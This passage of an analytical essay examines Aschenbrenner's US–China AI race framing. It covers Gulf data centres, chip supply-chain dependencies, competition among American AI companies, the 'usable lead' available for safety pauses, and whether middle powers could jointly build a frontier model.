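In May 2025, on the day he arrived in Riyadh, President Trump cancelled the Biden administration's rules on exporting AI chips to most of the world. Saudi Arabia and the UAE then made agreements of the kind Aschenbrenner had warned against. OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi as part of its Stargate programme, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026) describes the site as still under construction.

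If the site used as much power per H100 equivalent as the largest American sites, 200 megawatts would support more than 200,000 H100 equivalents, well above the total at any Chinese site in Epoch AI's November 2026 estimates. The full gigawatt would support about 1.2 million, but that is only 8% of the compute in the United States at the end of 2025, and the American total is growing fast. The UAE would also be mainly a landlord for an American developer, and Washington could stop supplying the chips.

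*Interconnected*, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, objected to describing AI as a two-country race between the US and China and called the Middle East the "swing vote" in AI. The region's money and energy give it bargaining power, but Huawei cannot make enough AI chips for Chinese customers, so it has few to offer a Gulf government that wants a frontier-sized cluster. A later *Interconnected* article described the region as swinging to American AI.

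The first known attack on data centres in the Gulf came from Iran, which bombed Amazon facilities in the UAE and Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel, Phenomenal World reports. Alexander (2026) argues in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* that the region is still an attractive place to build data centres. Epoch AI thought in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably would not derail the growth of compute. The attacks support Aschenbrenner's advice to keep AGI clusters in the United States, although he worried more about the host governments than about attacks from other countries.

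### Suppliers that both sides need

Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan would all fail the tests for a near-peer, but neither the United States nor China can build AI at its current pace without them. Epoch AI tracks three scarce inputs to AI chips: advanced processor wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC in Taiwan makes the wafers and does the packaging, and South Korean companies make most of the HBM. TSMC prints its most advanced wafers with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make.

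China uses the same suppliers at an earlier stage of the supply chain. It imported more than $42 billion of chipmaking equipment from Japan and about $35 billion from the Netherlands between 2020 and 2025, according to Index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*. SMIC and CXMT need such machines to make processors and memory in China, so the self-reliance effort that Beijing is funding still depends on foreign equipment.

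American companies are among those suppliers, though trade statistics understate their role. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain shift* reports that China's direct imports of chipmaking tools from the United States fell by more than a third in 2025, to about $2 billion, while imports from Singapore reached $5.7 billion and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. But three American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years. Charles Shi, an analyst quoted by Index.vn, attributes much of the shift to American companies expanding their factories in Southeast Asia.

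The United States also depends on other countries. American chipmakers buy more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, which has some 90% of the rare earths they need, according to Ruberry (2026), *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*. Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* (2026) notes that new factories in Arizona only partly reduce the risk, because they still need TSMC's expertise, Korean memory and Dutch machines.

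The size of a country's exports is a poor measure of this kind of power. Hong Kong has 11% of world trade in AI-related goods and Japan has 3%, according to the insurer Allianz Trade, cited in The Asset's *AI rewires trade*. Yet Hong Kong mostly re-exports goods made elsewhere, while chipmakers would struggle to replace some of Japan's machines and materials. Exporters also depend on their customers. AI-related goods make up 74% of Taiwan's exports, compared with 15% of America's, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. Taiwan would severely damage its own economy if it cut off its customers.

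In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner recognizes the danger of relying on Taiwan. He asks readers to imagine most of the world's uranium lying in Berlin in 1960, and notes that some analysts expected China to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, which is also his date for AGI. But he discusses this as a risk of war and does not work out how losing TSMC would affect the American lead.

A war over Taiwan would hurt China and the United States in different ways. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the chip supply chain as the United States, counting chips of all kinds across each economy. For frontier AI, the immediate loss would probably be greater for America, because TSMC makes nearly all of America's new AI processors, while SMIC could go on making Huawei's. But America would keep the chips it already has, so the growth of its compute would slow long before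 China could catch up. America had about 14 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and Chinese chipmakers would need about ten years at their 2026 output to bring China's stock up to that number.

### Rivals inside one country

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had nearly five times as much as Chinese companies legally owned. Governments once built the largest machines, but the private sector's share of supercomputing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025.

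OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Google therefore supplies a company whose models compete with its own. Anthropic would fail the third test for a near-peer for much the same reason as France, because it could not carry on if its suppliers cut it off.

By the other two tests, these companies are closer rivals to one another than China is to any of them. The three largest American AI data centres serve SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, and each has more than six times the computing capacity of the largest Chinese site that Epoch AI listed in November. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ranked alongside each other in British hacking tests, while the best Chinese models trailed by four to nine months.

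This matters because Aschenbrenner wants a lead mainly to buy time for safety. A developer can pause only for as long as its closest active rival needs to catch up:

usable lead = shortest lag among rivals that would keep going

Suppose one American company is a month ahead of another and eight months ahead of China. It can pause for one month without losing its lead, or for eight if the other American company pauses too. Export controls and better security could lengthen China's lag to two years, but the first company could still pause for only a month unless its American competitor agreed to wait.

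Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that competition could push every laboratory to race through the intelligence explosion, and that Western laboratories would have to coordinate if they wanted to use part of their lead to work on safety. His solution is a government project, which he expects by 2027 or 2028, in which the companies "voluntarily" merge. In December 2026 they were still competing for customers, chips and researchers. His account of the lead over China therefore depends on a merger that has not happened. Until it does, the most important competitors he left out of the international contest are American companies.

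### Reasons for naming only China

The strongest reason for leaving out other countries is that they were too far behind, and the compute figures support this. In the formula for the usable lead, a rival two years behind changes nothing if another is eight months behind, so Aschenbrenner could ignore France or India without affecting his conclusion. He also expected rising costs to reduce the number of competitors, and the 2026 chip shortage tended to reduce it too. CNAS (2026) argues that chip production now limits how fast anyone can add compute, which gives the United States more influence over who gets it.

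Aschenbrenner's decision to count allies with America is harder to defend. It works for Google DeepMind, whose American owner would fall under American law, but less well for governments. Japan and the Netherlands have restricted some sales of advanced machines to China, but their companies still supplied most of the $77 billion of equipment that China imported from the two countries in six years. France and Britain are paying for their own AI infrastructure partly to depend less on American companies. Aschenbrenner calls the coalition an "important free variable", so he did not take it for granted, but he counts it as one side when he measures the lead.

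A two-sided contest is also more useful as rhetoric. A lead over one opponent is a single number that a politician can promise to defend, but when several companies, some allied governments and a few essential suppliers are involved, the lead depends on who would cooperate with whom. The simpler picture makes Aschenbrenner's policies look more effective than they are, since most of them slow down China and only the merger would slow down competition at home. There is no evidence that he simplified the picture for effect, and China's size and resources gave him good grounds for choosing it as the rival.

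*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his account of national security helps to create the dangerous world it describes. The essay draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied why governments failed to remove threats to human survival in the twentieth century. Sears argued that leaders treated dangers such as nuclear weapons mainly as a matter of national defense rather than as a common threat to humanity. On this view, choosing a single enemy itself shapes policy, because it makes military secrecy seem natural and cooperation seem naive.

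The critics are right that a forecast can help bring itself about, and the congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI shows that some in Washington took the idea seriously. But a self-fulfilling forecast can still be accurate, and an account that named ten rivals could have fed the same fears. The criticism is also better supported for America than for China, where published policy up to December 2026 still put adoption and self-reliance ahead of a race to AGI. It is a good reason to be careful about describing AI development as a race, but it does not show that Aschenbrenner missed a stronger rival than China.

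### Could middle powers build a frontier model together?

Some people in Europe and elsewhere have proposed that middle powers pool their resources instead of choosing between American and Chinese AI. They often compare such a project to CERN, the European physics laboratory, or to Airbus, the aircraft maker that several European countries built up to compete with Boeing. The countries in the project would have a model that neither the United States nor China could switch off. They might also be more acceptable than either of those two countries as inspectors of an agreement between them.

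A coalition is more plausible than the countries' separate records suggest. Countries other than the United States and China host 18% of compute, nearly twice as much as China does. One frontier programme would use about 47,000 H100s for a year, and in February 2025 the European Commission proposed supporting "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If these were Blackwells, a single site would have roughly five times the necessary computing power. Canada, France, Israel and South Korea all have developers who have trained language models. If Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined, the coalition would also include the main suppliers of advanced wafers, lithography machines and memory, so it could bargain for chips.

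But much of that 18% is unavailable to such a project. American cloud companies own many of the chips in other countries, and Chinese companies rent about a million H100 equivalents abroad, equal to more than a quarter of the 18%. The coalition would still buy its processors from Nvidia or another American designer. ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts, which gives the US government influence over where they are sold. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence and would take a great risk by using their factories against its wishes.

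No coalition of middle powers has built a frontier model. Airbus took decades to catch up with Boeing, but a new aircraft could sell for thirty years, while an AI model can fall behind within months. A joint project would have to agree on a site, a budget and a chief developer, then hire researchers whom American companies can pay far more. DeepSeek's record suggests that a small, experienced team with a few thousand chips can get close to the frontier. A coalition's best chance may therefore be to give one capable company the chips and data it lacks, which would require the other governments to pay for a laboratory in another country.
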